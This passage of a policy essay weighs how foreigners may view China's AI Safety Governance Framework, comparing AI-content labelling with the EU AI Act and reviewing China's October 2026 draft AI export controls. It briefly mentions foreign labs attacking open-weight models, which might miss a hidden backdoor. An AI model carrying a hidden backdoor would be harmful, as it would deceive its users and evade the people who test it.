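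The document is much less help if the customer fears the Chinese state. A regulator that can order a company to change its model may alarm such a customer, even though it reassures those who worry about reckless companies. Stronger Chinese supervision could therefore increase distrust, especially in a foreign ministry or an army. The CAC supervises both safety and political content, so foreigners can't easily separate the two.

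China's content rules are a further obstacle. A publisher in Berlin doesn't want a model that avoids discussing certain events in Chinese history, even if doing so helped the model pass a test in China. The Chinese rules exempt services offered only abroad, so a company could train a separate version for export, but this costs money, and customers would need a way to check that the political training had been removed.

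Customers also can't easily tell which companies follow the framework, because it is voluntary and a company can say it complies without having to prove it. Wen Yuheng argued on CCTV News that following the framework earns credibility, but this is more convincing in China than in a country whose regulators have no role in it. The assessment system that Chinese experts propose would make claims of compliance more credible, but foreign customers would then have to trust Chinese laboratories and officials as well as the company.

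Tests by foreign laboratories would persuade more people than a company's declaration that it followed Chinese guidance. Open weights make such tests possible, because a university in Toronto can download a model and attack it without the developer's permission. The tests don't cover the filters in the developer's own service and might miss a well-hidden backdoor. Even so, published weights give foreigners a better check on misuse and false answers than the declaration does.

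Under the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, those who supply AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty, strictly obey their laws and accept their jurisdiction. This promise is more relevant to foreign governments than most of the framework. The initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs.

DeepSeek's behaviour in early 2025 shows why it matters whether companies keep that promise. The company told the Italian authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority responded with its order. In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed about two months later. Obeying local law did more for DeepSeek there than any Chinese safety document could have, though two cases with different regulators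 and laws aren't enough to prove a general rule.

### Labels under Chinese and European rules

Jiang also reports Hong's view that Framework 2.0 aligns Chinese measures with international practice. Hong's main example is the labelling and tracing of AI-generated content, which he says matches how the United States and the European Union approach synthetic media.

This comparison is weak on the American side because, when Hong wrote in 2025, the United States had no general federal requirement to label AI-generated content, although some states had passed or were considering their own rules.

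The European half of the comparison is much stronger. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act addresses the same problem as China's labelling rules, with similar methods. The table compares Article 50 with China's binding rules because they are more specific than the framework's advice.

| Question | China's labelling rules | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds the hidden mark? | The provider of the AI service | The provider of the AI system |
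| What must the hidden mark show? | That AI generated the content, and who the provider is | That AI generated or manipulated the content |
| Who adds the visible label? | Usually the provider | Whoever uses the system to make a deepfake, or to write published text on matters of public interest |
| What must platforms do? | Check for hidden marks and warn their users | Nothing under this article |
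| What are the main exceptions? | A user may ask for a copy without the visible label and takes over responsibility for it | Routine editing needs no hidden mark, and text needs no visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

Suppose a Chinese company sells an image generator to an advertising agency in Lyon, which uses it to make a realistic picture of a politician. Under the Chinese rules, the generator adds a visible notice to the picture and puts the provider's name in the file's metadata. If the notice is clear enough, it will probably also satisfy the agency's European duty to disclose the deepfake. If the agency asks for a copy without the notice, both the Chinese and European rules make the agency responsible for the label.

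The hidden mark may not satisfy the EU's AI Act, which requires marks to be effective and robust as far as this is technically feasible. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata, so the company might also need a watermark in the picture itself. Framework 2.0 recommends watermarks, so a company that had followed its voluntary advice as well as China's binding rules would have less work left to do.

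The two systems differ more in what they help officials do. The European mark tells people that a picture is artificial, while the Chinese one also identifies the provider, whose records could lead police to the author of a political satire as well as to a fraudster. The European rules allow a more discreet disclosure for satire and art, so that it doesn't spoil the work.

Hong is therefore right that the labelling methods are similar, but labelling is the easiest case because both sides want people to recognise deepfakes. Agreement is much harder on political content, since European law has nothing like a duty to uphold "core socialist values".

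TC260 lists missing records of training data as a risk in version 3.0, so a careful Chinese developer should have such records. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, even if the model is free and open. A Chinese company with good records could write that summary fairly quickly, if it was willing to publish it.

### What a company gains abroad

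Following Framework 2.0 doesn't give a company any legal advantage in Europe. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system meets the requirements if it follows the official European standards that cover them, but not if it follows Chinese guidance.

An emergency triage assistant, for example, is a high-risk system under the act. The act's requirements for such systems include risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. A supplier that had followed Framework 2.0 would already have logs and a way for staff to overrule the system. It would still have to rewrite its documents, test the assistant on patients like those in European hospitals and obey European data law. Following the framework might save the supplier some engineering, but so might following the American risk management framework.

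The gain could be larger in countries with few AI rules of their own. A small health ministry may have neither the staff to write a standard nor a laboratory to test a model. If it borrows China's risk list and grading system, Chinese companies will already know the requirements, and they would benefit even if the framework didn't match what regulators asked for before.

Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CCTV News that version 3.0 emphasizes helping developing countries build AI capacity and offers a practical reference for global AI safety governance. Training courses and shared test methods would probably spread Chinese standards faster than the document alone. Such help can benefit both the countries that receive it and China's commercial interests. A ministry that accepts it should still check whether the methods work equally well with products from outside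 China.

Some foreign governments may want the content controls that put off other buyers, such as a publisher in Berlin. A government that censors its own internet could keep the question banks and pass marks but replace the Chinese list of forbidden subjects with its own.

### A mainly domestic document with an English translation

Sheehan and Singer ask whether Framework 2.0 is mainly for foreigners or for people in China. The answer matters because a document written for diplomatic effect is weak evidence of what Chinese regulators will do. If it is written mainly for Chinese officials and developers, it is more likely to reflect the regulators' real views and to lead to standards.

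Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's audience is mainly domestic. Their best evidence is that version 1.0 led to Chinese technical standards. They also note that the launch took place during Cybersecurity Week, a "thoroughly domestic event". China could easily have presented the framework the following week, when world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Instead, China used those meetings to announce an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which Sheehan and Singer describe as a fairly vague call for other countries to spread AI through their economies as China is doing.

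Some evidence supports the other side. The framework refers to the 2023 initiative and calls for countries to share information about new threats. The first two versions both came with an official English translation. SESEC notes that the translation of Framework 2.0 is in the same file as the Chinese text, so the drafters must have planned the translation before the launch.

An English translation is limited evidence of diplomacy, because it also has a practical use inside the Chinese market. Foreign companies that do business in China need to know what Chinese regulators might require next, and SESEC exists partly to tell European industry about documents like the framework. Producing a translation also takes less work than negotiating an agreement.

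Version 3.0 fits the same pattern. According to Xinhua, TC260 released it at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in 2026. The English text again follows the Chinese. The new references to international bodies give diplomats more material to use, but most of the document is still guidance for developers and operators on building and running AI systems.

Sheehan and Singer think China uses the framework abroad to "lead by example", not to prepare for any particular treaty. This seems right, and the framework's domestic purpose may make the example more persuasive. A foreign official has more reason to take an emergency stop seriously if Chinese companies expect their own regulator to ask about it.

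### The framework in China's AI diplomacy

The framework borrows much of its international language from Chinese diplomacy. The 2023 initiative refers to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security and gives equal weight to development and security. TC260 introduces its principles in version 3.0 with the same Chinese phrases. The diplomatic documents reveal more than the framework about what China is seeking from other countries.

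China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan covered safety alongside AI infrastructure, open-source cooperation, technical standards and help for developing countries. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University, uses the plan as the starting point for its survey of later developments.

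President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at the APEC summit that autumn. According to AI Safety in China, he said the organisation would promote collaboration on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Version 3.0 of the framework gives the organisation the same three tasks, so the standards committee evidently followed the diplomatic proposal.

The Jamestown Foundation reports that the organisation gained 29 founding members in July 2026 and is based in Shanghai. One of its aims is to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries. Geopolitechs had expected it to become China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad, taking over that role from the China AI Safety and Development Network, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

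The forums that the framework mentions have changed accordingly. According to Geopolitechs, Framework 2.0 lists the UN, APEC, the G20, BRICS and other multilateral bodies. The United States belongs to the first three. In version 3.0, TC260's principle on international cooperation names only the new organisation, though it says other authoritative and open platforms also have a role. China will find it easier to promote its standards in a body that it founded and hosts, but countries outside the organisation have less reason to accept the results.

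### The export controls of October 2026

While China was encouraging other countries to use its AI, it proposed limits on what Chinese companies may export. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft adds 14 technologies to the banned list and 26 to the restricted list.

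Twenty-three of these 40 technologies concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

Yicai Global describes the revision as routine management of the technology trade, not directed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as China's latest move to limit transfers of technology that the country considers vital to national security and to competition with Washington. Both can be true, because a routine update of a list can still serve a strategic purpose.

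The most detailed explanation came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It said most AI technology could still be exported freely and the rules focused on data, sensitive uses and computing power. China would ban the export of large models trained on "core data" and restrict models trained on "important data", whatever their size. Under China's Data Security Law, core data are those that matter most to national security, the economy and public welfare, and important data are one level below.

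Models trained on ordinary web pages and books would presumably face few difficulties under the data rules. A medical model trained on the records of millions of Chinese patients might face more, since officials could classify such records as important data. The rules could therefore affect specialised products more than general chatbots. A developer that hopes to export a model would have a reason to keep sensitive Chinese data out of it from the start.

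The proposed restrictions also depend on how foreigners use a model. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), they apply when a company transfers the technology itself or installs it on servers abroad. They don't cover access through websites, mobile apps or APIs, the connections through which other programs use an online service.

This distinction protects Chinese technology but makes foreign trust harder to win. Customers who use an online service send their data to the Chinese company, which worried the Italian and South Korean regulators. Customers who run the model themselves keep their data but need the transfer that China wants to control. If registration became slow or uncertain, cautious customers would lose the option that suits them best, while the online service, which they trust least, would remain freely available.

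The procedure seems to have been quick so far. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered since the announcement and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. The report came six days after the draft was published and more than three weeks before the comment period ended, so either the ministries had begun to apply the new policy early or the companies had used an existing procedure. In both cases, the registrations fit Concordia AI's view that the controls don't mean the end of open-weight models.

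Foreign customers may still become more careful. A company that builds products on a Chinese model has to consider whether officials will approve the next version. It can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but an old model loses value as competitors improve. The controls also weaken China's complaint, which TC260 repeats in version 3.0, that other countries use export controls to cut off AI supplies. A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia now has reason to worry about restrictions from both the United States and China.

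The most important effect for safety may be on the release of model weights. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a developer that only publishes a model doesn't have to tell the CAC. If open release counts as an export that needs registration, officials will see the most capable Chinese models before anyone abroad can download them. The published explanation justifies the controls by citing data, sensitive uses and computing power, but doesn't mention jailbreaking or tests for weapons knowledge. Registration could still give China a legal way to delay a model that makes hacking much easier, which the framework can't do because its advice is voluntary.
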